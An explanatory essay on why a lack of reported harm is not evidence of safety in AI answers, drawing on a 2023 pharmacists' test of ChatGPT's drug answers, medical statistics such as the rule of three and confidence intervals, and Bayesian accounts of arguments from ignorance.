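# Absence of evidence and evidence of safety in AI answers

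## What the error is

People ask AI models safety questions, such as whether two medicines can be taken together, whether a chemical is toxic, whether a software package has a security hole, or whether a code change will break anything. The answer has to rest on a *record*, meaning a body of reports such as a drug database, the scientific literature, a public list of software flaws or a patient's notes. Quite often the record contains no report of the harm in question. It is then a *blank record* on that point, however much it holds about other things.

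A record can be blank because researchers searched for a harm in a way that would probably have found it, or because nobody searched. Only the first is *evidence of safety*. An answer gives *false reassurance* when it ignores this difference and presents a thing as safe, or safer than the evidence supports. Logicians call this mistake the argument from ignorance, which means taking a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. The name probably goes back to John Locke in the late seventeenth century. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same mistake in fluent and confident prose, and the person who asked usually cannot see what the model checked, or whether it checked anything.

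### The pharmacists' test of 2023

Pharmacists at Long Island University produced an early example in 2023, when they tested the free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. That version and its scores are long out of date. Later tests of drug answers, such as *RxSafeBench* (2025), used far more cases and other models, many of which are now dated too.

People had sent the questions to the university's drug information service over 16 months in 2022 and 2023. According to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), a release from the pharmacists' professional society on PR Newswire, the team first researched and answered 45 questions itself, and a second investigator reviewed every answer. The team then put 39 of the questions to ChatGPT and judged 10 of the replies satisfactory. Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan (2024) later reported in *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource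 for medication-related questions* that, of the other 29 replies, 11 did not answer the question directly, 11 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some failing in more than one way. ChatGPT gave references in only eight replies, and all eight included invented ones.

One question put to ChatGPT was whether Paxlovid, the antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that no interactions had been reported, according to PR Newswire. The two can interact because Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which strongly inhibits CYP3A, an enzyme that breaks down verapamil and many other medicines. More verapamil then stays in the blood, and the patient's blood pressure can drop too far. The label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2023 opens with a boxed warning about interactions of this kind. Prescribing information from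 the manufacturer, Pfizer, lists calcium channel blockers, the class that includes verapamil, as the second most commonly reported group of drugs taken with Paxlovid in cases of serious reactions.

The six questions that ChatGPT was never asked are the most interesting ones here. The researchers dropped them because the published literature was too thin to support an answer based on data. This is reasonable, since marking an answer requires something to check it against. But these are the questions most likely to have no evidence, and the right reply to them may be some version of "nobody knows". Without them, the test could catch a model that overlooked a known danger, but was much less likely to catch one that called something safe when nobody knew whether it was.

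### Three errors, and how they differ from fabrication

People often complain that language models make things up. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of AI-written hospital notes on poisoned patients, defines a fabrication as content that nobody can trace to the clinical data, or that the data directly contradict. The pharmacists got a serious fabrication when they asked ChatGPT how to convert a spinal dose of baclofen, a drug for muscle spasms, into a dose by mouth. They could find no established conversion ratio. Grossman told CNN, in a story KSL ran as *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds*, that the chatbot supplied a ratio anyway and credited it to two medical organisations that had issued no such guidance. It then mixed up the units in its worked example, so the result was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

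False reassurance can come about without any invention of that sort. Three separate errors lead to it.

One error is misreporting the record by claiming that nothing is documented when something is, as in the answer about Paxlovid and verapamil. This is harder to catch than a fabrication. A suspicious reader can look up an invented reference, but can check "No interactions have been reported" only by doing the whole search again. The error resembles an omission. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, counts omissions as a type of hallucination and adds that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug) may do as much harm as inventing a fact. Misreporting the record is arguably worse than a plain omission, because a reader who notices that an answer doesn't mention interactions may still ask someone, while a reader who has been told that none are on file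 probably won't. The model can make this error without having seen the warnings, if it answers from memory and its training text contained little on the drug.

A different error is to search properly, find nothing, and infer safety from that. Suppose no study has tested two drugs together and no doctor has reported on the combination. A model correctly reports that it found nothing, then adds that the patient can take them together. Checking the database won't expose the error, because the model described the record accurately. The combination may be safe, as many unstudied ones presumably are, but the model had no grounds for saying so.

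Software that chooses medicines can produce the same error with a number instead of a sentence. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on one such system, cautions about this in its own results. The system's interaction database is built from side effect reports that people happened to send in, and it contains only known interactions. A low number of listed interactions in the system's recommendations is therefore evidence that it avoids known risks, but not evidence about rare, new or undocumented ones.

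*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *over-closure* for a "no" that rests on an incomplete source. In one of its examples, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, even though the titles are the same in both cases. Similarly, when a medical condition is missing from a list of contraindications, the right answer depends on whether the list is complete for the question at hand.

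In the remaining error, the model treats a fact missing from what the user typed as normal. For example, a doctor's note on a patient who may have a blood clot in the lung does not mention whether the patient has coughed up blood, and the model calculates the patient's risk as though the note had ruled it out. Vera Zúñiga (2026) points out in *Unknown is not normal* that an unknown finding is different from a normal one. In his simulated emergency cases, a system that treated missing facts as normal placed about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. If the model wrote "the patient has not coughed up blood", this would be a fabrication by the definition above, and the doctor might spot it. Often, though, the model doesn't write this and only counts the missing fact as a zero in its calculation, so the doctor sees only the total.

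Missing facts carry information in some settings. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) studied 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit. Doctors there tend to reserve an arterial blood gas test, which is invasive, for patients in acute respiratory distress, so a missing result suggests that the doctor saw no sign of distress. A simple statistical model predicted deaths better when its data also showed which tests had not been run. Language models did not use that information until the researchers gave them an instruction on how to interpret it. But the inference works only because a trained person looked at the patient and decided against the test. Someone describing symptoms to a chatbot at home has usually left a fact out because they did not know it mattered.

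Distinguishing these errors helps because their remedies have little in common. Better search corrects misreporting. It doesn't help when a patient's note is incomplete, because the model has to ask for the missing information. It also doesn't help when nobody has studied a pair of drugs, because there is no report to find, and the model can only get the wording of its answer right.

### Why "no evidence" hides the error

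The standard phrases for a lack of evidence are ambiguous, and were so long before chatbots used them. *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, a 2013 article in the medical journal JAMA by the physician R. Scott Braithwaite, criticizes the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" (EBM is evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in formal studies). Braithwaite observed that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths, or that an ambulance is better than a taxi for someone with acute bleeding in the gut. If evidence means a formal test in a large enough study, both statements are correct, because nobody has run the study, but they are absurd as advice. Braithwaite counted 3,055 uses of the phrase in MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, almost as many as for "decision analysis", a common framework for using evidence to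 make decisions.

He called the phrase "ambiguous while seeming precise". It covers several states of knowledge, which he matched to the letter grades that the US Preventive Services Task Force gives to treatments and screening tests, and he proposed a plainer sentence for each. His essay is about whether treatments help, so the right-hand column below adapts his distinctions to the question of whether something does harm.

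| Grade | Braithwaite's plainer wording, in short | The same state of knowledge about a harm |
|---|---|---|
| D | Studies have proved that it has no benefit | Good studies looked for the harm and would probably have found it |
| I, with nothing else to go on | The evidence is inconclusive and we don't know what is best | Nobody has studied the harm, or the studies settle nothing |
| I, with other knowledge | The evidence is inconclusive, but experience or other knowledge points one way | No study settles it, but the way the drugs work suggests trouble |
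| C | A close call: the risks exceed the benefits for some patients only | The harm is real for some people and negligible for others |

Only the top row is evidence of safety, but "there is no evidence of harm" can be used to describe any row.

The confusion also has a different consequence when the claim is about harm instead of benefit. Braithwaite worried that patients would lose useful treatments because a doctor or an insurer would hear "proved useless" when the treatment had never been properly tested. When the claim is about harm, the listener hears "proved harmless" and takes a pill or installs software that may be unsafe. Braithwaite also worried that the phrase sounds like expertise and so encourages people to set aside their own experience and intuition, even when the studies offer nothing to replace them. That worry applies to claims about both benefit and harm.

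Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached a similar view from newspaper headlines in his December 2021 essay *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is a Red Flag for Bad Science Communication*. According to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (2021), science writers say "no evidence" both of things that are plausible, and quite likely true, but that nobody has checked yet, and of things that hard evidence has shown to be false. His examples, which the blogger CAV quotes in *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'* (2021), come from the pandemic. A reader sees that there is no evidence that the coronavirus passes between humans, then none that links it to indoor dining, then none that a new strain spreads faster, and each time the opposite proves true about a month later. The reader then sees that there is no evidence that vaccine complications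 killed 45,000 people. Here the phrase means that the claim is false, but the reader has good reason to disregard the statement.

A day later, Alexander's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gave another example. The Financial Times had used "no evidence" of a study on whether a new variant of the virus was less lethal. According to the addendum, the study had merely failed to reject the null hypothesis, meaning its data were not strong enough to rule out that there was no difference. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus probability that the variant was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, and soon climbed to 80%. Forecasters treated the study as one modest piece of information among many, which readers can't do from a headline with the words "no evidence".

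Alexander proposed writing "no evidence either way" for an untested claim and saying outright when scientists think a claim is false. *Law of No Evidence*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats "no evidence" as a deliberate trick for switching between "this is false" and "no peer-reviewed trial has proved this". Several commenters there thought ordinary confusion and professional caution were a more likely explanation, which seems right for most cases. One of them found even "either way" too weak. If your partner asks whether there is any milk left and you haven't opened the fridge, you say you haven't looked rather than report a lack of evidence.

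The press coverage of the Paxlovid question shows how easily careful people miss the distinction. None of the three accounts quotes ChatGPT's reply word for word. In the PR Newswire version, ChatGPT said that no interactions "had been reported", which is a claim about the record. In MedCity News' *ChatGPT Does a Bad Job of Answering People's Medication Questions, Study Finds*, it said that there is no interaction, and in CNN's story on KSL, it said that the two medicines would cause no adverse effects when taken together. Both of these are claims about what happens in a patient's body. The interaction is documented, so ChatGPT was wrong in all three versions and the difference hardly mattered. For two drugs with no interaction on record, the first version would have been true and the other two would have been false reassurance.

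## The view that finding no harm shows little

Medical statisticians have warned against the argument from ignorance for decades, usually in discussing trials that compared a treatment with something else and found no clear difference between the groups of patients. They hold that even such a trial often shows very little. If they are right, a search that finds nothing on two drugs shows even less, because perhaps nobody has ever studied the two together.

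### What "not significant" means

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note in the British medical journal BMJ, is the classic statement of the view. Altman and Bland objected to the way doctors read P values. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments do equally well. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when this chance is below 5%. Many call a trial "negative" when its result is not significant, as though it had shown that the treatments do equally well. Altman and Bland wrote that such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference.

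How much a non-significant result means depends on the trial's *power*, the chance that it will give a significant result if a difference of a certain size exists. Power is one kind of *detection probability*, the chance that someone would by now have found and reported a harm if it were real. Small trials have little power. Suppose a fifth of patients do badly on the usual treatment and each group has 50 people. Chance alone will often make two such groups differ by 8 percentage points, and the difference must reach about 16 points for the P value to fall below 5%. If a new treatment raised the rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 30%, the trial would fail to detect the increase roughly three times in four.

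Trials this weak were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey by Freiman and colleagues of 71 trials in the New England Journal of Medicine with P values above 0.1. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

Their worst example is a trial comparing octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an injection that closes off a vein, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. Two identical treatments would also give a significant result about 5% of the time, because the significance threshold is set at that rate. The trial was therefore about as likely to come out "negative" whether or not the difference was real, so its result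 was almost no evidence either way. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Weak trials can also mislead as a group. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Pooled, the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Only five were significant on their own, so doctors were slow to recognize the drug's value. Someone who counted each non-significant trial as evidence against streptokinase would have found 19 trials against it and five in favor. An AI model makes the same mistake when it summarizes a set of abstracts by saying "most studies found no effect".

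Both examples concern benefits. Harms are generally harder to detect, because researchers size a trial for its main outcome and serious side effects tend to be much rarer than that outcome. Altman and Bland also listed several dangers for which people were then citing an absence of evidence, including the spread of "mad cow disease" to humans and a link between cot deaths and antimony in mattresses. Seven months later, the British government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human brain disease, but the mattress theory did not hold up. Altman and Bland advised asking first whether "no evidence" means that there is no information at all and, if there are data, looking at the size of the possible effect and not just a P value.

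### What a confidence interval leaves open

The usual tool for this is the *confidence interval*, a range of values around a study's best estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Loosely, effects inside the interval fit the data reasonably well, and the study is evidence against those outside it.

In a 2004 BMJ editorial that reused Altman and Bland's title, Phil Alderson gave an example from a trial of two programmes to reduce the spread of HIV. Under one programme, people caught the virus at 0.94 times the rate in the comparison group, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.45. Under the other, the ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.58. The second interval is consistent with preventing more than a third of infections and with raising them by more than half, so the ratio of 1.00 does not prove that the second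 programme did nothing.

Hawkins and Samuels (2021) suggest comparing the confidence interval with the smallest benefit or harm that would matter to a patient. If the whole interval lies between those two limits, the study has ruled out any important effect. If it extends past the limit for harm, an important harm remains possible, whatever the P value. If nobody can agree on the limits in advance, they advise at least describing the range.

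Reading the confidence interval can turn a reassuring result into a worrying one. The RIGHT-2 trial gave 1,149 people with a suspected stroke either glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels, or a comparison treatment before they reached hospital. The odds of a poor outcome were 1.25 times as high with the drug, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.60 and a P value of 0.08. "No significant increase in poor outcomes" would have been a correct summary, but it would have left out that nearly all of the interval lies on the side of harm, with odds up to 60% higher. The RIGHT-2 researchers pointed this out, and Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) praise them for it in *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation ... was common*.

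Researchers often treat a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. Hemming and her colleagues read the abstracts of 50 trials with non-significant main results, all published between 2017 and 2020 in four leading journals. In 28 abstracts, the conclusion was in effect that the treatments did not differ, and in 19 it focused on the lack of statistical significance. One acknowledged uncertainty. Only four of the 50 gave any justification for a finding of no difference. One of the trials tested whether a procedure to widen the heart's arteries helps people with angina exercise for longer. Its abstract reported no increase beyond placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 9 seconds less to 42 seconds more, which includes the 30-second gain the trial's designers had hoped for. An AI model that reads only abstracts, as many search tools let it do, will often be working from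 conclusions that already contain this error.

The same mistake occurs outside medicine, in a dispute over whether a virus called PRV threatens wild Pacific salmon. Polinski and colleagues infected salmon in a laboratory, measured several signs of physical strain, and rejected all three hypotheses about the harmful effects of infection because the results were not significant. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticizes them for this, quoting a widely read 2019 Nature commentary that said scientists should never conclude there is "no difference" just because a P value is above a threshold.

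Perneger and Gayet-Ageron think treating the warning as a rule means discarding good evidence. For *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), they collected 169 non-significant main results from trials published in six leading journals in 2021. In 77% of cases, the 95% interval excluded the benefit the trial was designed to detect. About half of the results supported "no effect" over that benefit by more than 100 to 1. Many non-significant results from large modern trials therefore show that a treatment fails to do what its developers hoped.

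This correction is fair, but it applies poorly to safety. The researchers in these trials chose what size of benefit to look for, and a large benefit is easier to rule out than a small one. Two of the trials had similar results and similar intervals, but the evidence was evenly balanced in the trial with a target of a 21% reduction in risk, and favoured "no effect" by almost 10 to 1 in the trial with a target of 30%. Ruling out a large effect is little evidence against a small one, and a small increase in risk matters when the side effect is fatal. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron also counted only the main outcomes, which each trial was big enough to study.

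*Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important*, in the Medical Journal of Australia, makes the more modest point that non-significant trials differ in how useful they are. It compares two such trials. One, of N95 respirators, had a confidence interval suggesting that they probably had no benefit, so it could guide decisions. The other, of the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir, could not, because its results fitted both benefit and harm.

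### The rule of three

Sometimes the harm has not occurred at all, as when a surgeon has done 30 operations without a death and would like to call the operation safe. A simple formula shows how much evidence those 30 operations provide.

Let *r* be the true risk per patient. The chance that one patient escapes the harm is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* independent patients all escape it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The upper 95% bound is the risk at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

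(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very nearly −*r*, so *nr* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

| Patients, none harmed | Bound by the rule, 3/*n* | Exact bound | Chance of a clean run if the harm strikes 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 90% |
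| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 5% |

Thirty operations without a death are thus compatible with a death rate of almost one in ten. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) note in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that after no events in *n* patients, three in the next *n* would be quite possible.

Later writers usually credit the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, for example, credits them with proposing it first. The rule reached surgeons through Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had reported a major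 blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still consistent with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in 12 of every 100.

The rule depends on assumptions that safety records often don't meet. The patients must be independent, and 300 operations by one excellent surgeon are not a fair sample of all surgeons. According to a BMJ blog on evidence-based medicine, the harm must also be rare without the treatment, since otherwise a few extra cases are hard to notice among the ordinary ones. Most medicines reach the market after studies in relatively few people, according to the same blog, so uncommon harms are unlikely to be found before then.

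Above all, somebody must notice and report the harm. If doctors report only one case in ten, 300 patients with no reported harm are no stronger evidence than 30 carefully watched patients with no harm, and the bound rises from 1% back to 10%. For the questions people ask AI models, *n* is often unknown. A drug interaction database with no entry for a pair of drugs does not normally include the number of people who have taken both, so 3/*n* cannot be calculated.

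### How a study can show "no important difference"

A study can still show safety. It cannot prove that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is too small to matter if researchers design it to.

Before seeing any data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. In an *equivalence* trial, the whole confidence interval must fall within the margin in both directions. A *non-inferiority* trial tests only whether the new treatment is worse by more than the margin, so only the unfavourable end of the interval counts. Both designs change what the trial has to prove. In an ordinary trial, the starting assumption is that the treatments do equally well, and a small or careless study leaves that assumption standing. Because an equivalence trial starts from the assumption that they differ by at least the margin, a study with too few patients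 fails to show that they are equivalent.

Rafael Perera, a professor of medical statistics at Oxford, points out that a smaller margin for extra harm requires more evidence. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If 2% of people suffer a certain side effect on either of two drugs, and researchers want a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point, they need about 4,100 people in each group under the standard formula. To rule out an increase of half a point, they need about 16,500 in each.

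Perhaps for this reason, such trials are a minority. Of the 431 trial reports that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron read in full, 43 were non-inferiority trials. Another weakness is that if patients stop taking their pills or staff overlook side effects, the two groups look more alike, which in an equivalence trial favours the conclusion the researchers wanted. The margin is also a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and patients and manufacturers may well disagree about that.

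### A bound is not a probability

A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together probably wants to know how likely they are to cause harm. The statisticians' methods do not give that likelihood. After 300 patients without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the risk, but the true risk may be one in a million, and the formula does not show which values below the bound are more likely. Eypasch warns against a related mistake, which is to think an operation is more dangerous because a smaller series gives a higher upper bound.

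Using the bound as if it were the risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a hospital has an established operation that kills 2% of patients and a new one with no deaths in 30. If, to be safe, it treats the 10% bound as the new operation's risk, it will keep the old one, even if everything else known about the new one suggests that it is safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They would have the hospital use everything it knows, including what it had reason to believe before the first operation, which it needs to turn the bound into a probability.

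Without that step, the view is least useful where there is the least evidence. If nobody has studied a pair of drugs, *n* is zero and the data exclude no rate of harm. That is equally true of two skin creams and two strong sedatives, though any pharmacist would worry more about the sedatives.

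## The view that silence is always some evidence

Bayesians can include the pharmacist's greater worry about the sedatives in the calculation as a starting probability. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them using Bayes' rule. They start with how likely a harm seemed before anyone checked the record, then work out how much a blank record should change that. In their view, a blank record should lower the probability of harm, though perhaps by very little, whenever a report would be more likely if the harm were real than if it weren't.

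### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, reversed the medical slogan. His example comes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a fifth column, a hidden group working for the enemy, was waiting to strike all at once.

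Yudkowsky replied that a fifth column might well hold back, but that an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. His proof needs only the fact that an average lies between the numbers that go into it:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

Here H is the claim that a fifth column exists, E is seeing sabotage, and ¬E is seeing none. P(H | E) and P(H | ¬E) are the probabilities of H after each observation. Your probability beforehand, P(H), is the average of these two, weighted by how likely you think each observation is. So if seeing sabotage would raise the probability of a fifth column, seeing none must lower it. The same holds when H is a drug interaction and E is a report of harm.

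Some readers of the essay objected that Warren probably had three possibilities in mind: no saboteurs, disorganized saboteurs, and an organized group that planned to wait. Suppose he gave each a probability of one third. Disorganized saboteurs would surely have acted by February, and an organized group would surely have waited. The quiet then rules out disorganized saboteurs and leaves the other two possibilities at a half each. The probability that there are any saboteurs falls from two thirds to a half, as the proof requires, but the probability of an organized group rises from a third to a half. On this reading, Warren reasoned correctly from mistaken initial beliefs.

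The readers' point matters for medicines because some of their harms also appear late. Suppose a new drug has a 5% chance of causing liver damage within weeks, a 5% chance of causing cancer after twenty years, and a 90% chance of causing neither. Doctors watch patients closely for two years and see no liver damage. The chance that the drug does some harm falls from 10% to 5.3%, but the chance that it causes cancer rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. An AI model would be wrong to cite those two years as evidence against cancer, even though they are good evidence that the drug is safer overall.

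### How much a blank record counts

Yudkowsky's proof gives only the direction of the change. The size depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, as judged before anyone looks at the record. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that a real harm would be on record by now. Assume for the moment that nobody ever reports a harm that isn't real. Then the probability of harm after a blank record is

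*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The numerator, *p*(1 − *d*), is the chance that the harm is real and has gone unreported. The denominator adds 1 − *p*, the chance that the record is blank because there is no harm to report.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of drugs interact dangerously, so *p* is 10%. If *d* is 90%, doctors have reported 90 of the dangerous pairs. The other 10 have blank records, as do the 900 harmless pairs. Of the 910 pairs with blank records, 10 are dangerous, which is 1.1%. If *d* is only 5%, doctors have reported 5 of the dangerous pairs, and the other 95 are among 995 pairs with blank records. A blank record then lowers the probability of harm only from 10% to 9.5%.

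| Probability of harm beforehand (*p*) | After a blank record, *d* = 5% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% | *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 49% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The table is consistent with both slogans. Absence of evidence is evidence of absence in every cell, since each number is lower than its row's starting number. But in the 5% column the evidence is so weak that a doctor could ignore it, which is the situation Altman and Bland warned about. Yudkowsky makes the same allowance for fossils, which form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a species never existed.

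False reports make silence even weaker evidence of safety. If *f* is the chance that a report of harm appears when there is no harm, a blank record multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). When *f* equals *d*, the multiplier is 1 and the blank record is no evidence either way. The octreotide trial came close to this. Finding no harm in a trial with 90% power and a 5% rate of false alarms would have cut the odds of harm to about a tenth of what they were before.

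Weak silences can also add up. If 50 independent studies each had a 5% chance of detecting a real harm, the chance that all 50 would miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If none of them detects it, a 10% starting probability of harm falls to 0.8%. This calculation only works if the studies are independent. Fifty websites that copy one interaction database count as a single search, so an AI model that finds nothing on several of them has no more evidence than it had after checking the first.

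### A drug with no observed toxic effects

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn used the same mathematics to explain why some arguments from ignorance seem reasonable and others absurd. Logic textbooks often illustrate the fallacy with "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". But scientists often argue that a drug is not toxic because tests have found no toxic effects, and few people object. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". The ghost argument is weak because no test we have would be likely to detect a ghost, or the absence of one, and because ghosts are improbable to begin with.

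They also explained why finding a toxic effect usually persuades people more than finding none. Suppose a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of harmless ones, and that a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic. After a positive result, the drug is 93% likely to be toxic, but after a negative result, it is only 76% likely to be harmless. According to a later review, *Rational argument, rational inference*, the positive argument is "typically" stronger, meaning that this holds over a broad range of plausible values.

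The pattern can reverse when toxicity is unlikely from the start. If only 10% of such drugs are toxic, a drug with the same negative result is 97% likely to be harmless, while one with a positive result is only 61% likely to be toxic. But the drug was already 90% likely to be harmless before the test. Answers about safety can mislead when they present a search as the reason for confidence that mostly existed beforehand. For the earlier pair of drugs with a 10% chance of interacting and a 5% detection probability, finding no reported interactions raises the probability that they are safe together from 90% to only 90.5%. It is accurate to say "These are probably safe together", but misleading to say "I found no reported interactions, so these are probably safe together", because "so" implies that the conclusion rests on the search.

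In a 2004 experiment, Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people weigh silence in this way. They gave people short dialogues on two topics, one of them a drug's side effects. They varied whether the evidence was positive or negative, whether it came from one study or 50, and how firmly a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion. All three made a difference in the expected direction.

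Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the test with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, such as whether privatizing public transport is beneficial. They varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of studies. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The other differences were significant but very small. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while stronger prior belief averaged 4.47 and weaker prior belief 4.32. The negative arguments were also not quite cases of silence, since the one about transport argued that privatization is not beneficial, which is different from finding no evidence that it is.

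Their next experiment did use silence. Each of 72 undergraduates judged arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and a set of hospital notes. One argument inferred that staff had left out part of a routine procedure because the notes didn't mention it. On every topic, people found silence less convincing than a direct statement, but how much less depended heavily on the topic. Hahn and colleagues compare this to asking whether a colleague is coming to a picnic and learning that he hasn't said he isn't. His silence means very little if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, it means he is coming.

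Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the account to circular and slippery slope arguments and fitted a Bayesian model to the ratings from the 73 participants. These experiments are fairly good evidence that people know which factors should matter, but much weaker evidence that people weigh them correctly, since nobody can say what the correct rating was for an argument about public transport.

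### When nobody looked

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), the philosopher Christopher Stephens examines when the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used the motto in 2002 after United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens argues that if inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings in a country with such weapons than in one without, finding none was evidence that Iraq didn't have them. This holds however probable the weapons seemed beforehand, unless someone was already certain of them.

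That conclusion depends on everything else the person knows. The absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so its smoothness is not evidence either way.

Silence is also no evidence if nobody has looked. Stephens gives the example of a drug that nobody has checked for harmful side effects, and says that we should not become even slightly more confident that it has none. In the formula, *d* is zero and the probability of harm stays at *p*. So the "always" in the Bayesian slogan applies only to absence of evidence in Stephens's sense, where someone has searched and found none.

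In practice, *d* is rarely exactly zero for a medicine on the market. If millions of people have taken two common drugs together for decades, some doctor might have noticed a dramatic reaction even if no researcher has studied the combination. For two rarely used drugs, or a harm that looks like ordinary old age, *d* may be too close to zero to matter in practice. Stephens warns that his argument doesn't show how much anyone's belief should change.

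### When people have reasons to keep quiet

People may also be silent because they know something and choose not to say it. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied job and university references that praise the wrong things. They showed 95 students an application to study mathematics from an invented pupil, James. Some then read a reference from his maths teacher that mentioned only his punctuality and smart appearance, and their opinion of him fell. The same faint praise had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met James once a term, and it raised opinions slightly when the teacher had already praised his mathematics.

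The explanation is that a maths teacher who thought well of James's mathematics would have said so. To capture this, Harris and colleagues distinguish between a source affirming a claim, denying it, and saying nothing about it. Silence lowers the probability of a claim only if silence is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A tutor who knows nothing of James's maths is about equally likely to be silent about it whether James is good at it or not. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, the journal version of the work (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), describes the students' inference as an implicit argument from ignorance.

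The distinction is useful for drug safety, because a database entry recording no interaction between two drugs is different from having no entry for them. Silence can also be evidence of harm. Suppose a company has tested its drug together with another, and there is a 10% chance that the combination is harmful. The company publishes 80% of good results but only 20% of bad ones. If it has published nothing, it either withheld a bad result (10% × 80% = 8%) or never got around to publishing a good one (90% × 20% = 18%). The probability of harm is now 8/26, or about 31%, up from 10%.

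This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's proof. Someone who knew only that the company had published no bad result would correctly lower the probability of harm from 10% to about 8%. Learning that it had published no good result either would raise the probability to 31%. An AI model that searches only for reports of harm would miss that fact. To use it, the model would also have to know that the company had run the test, which outsiders often don't know.

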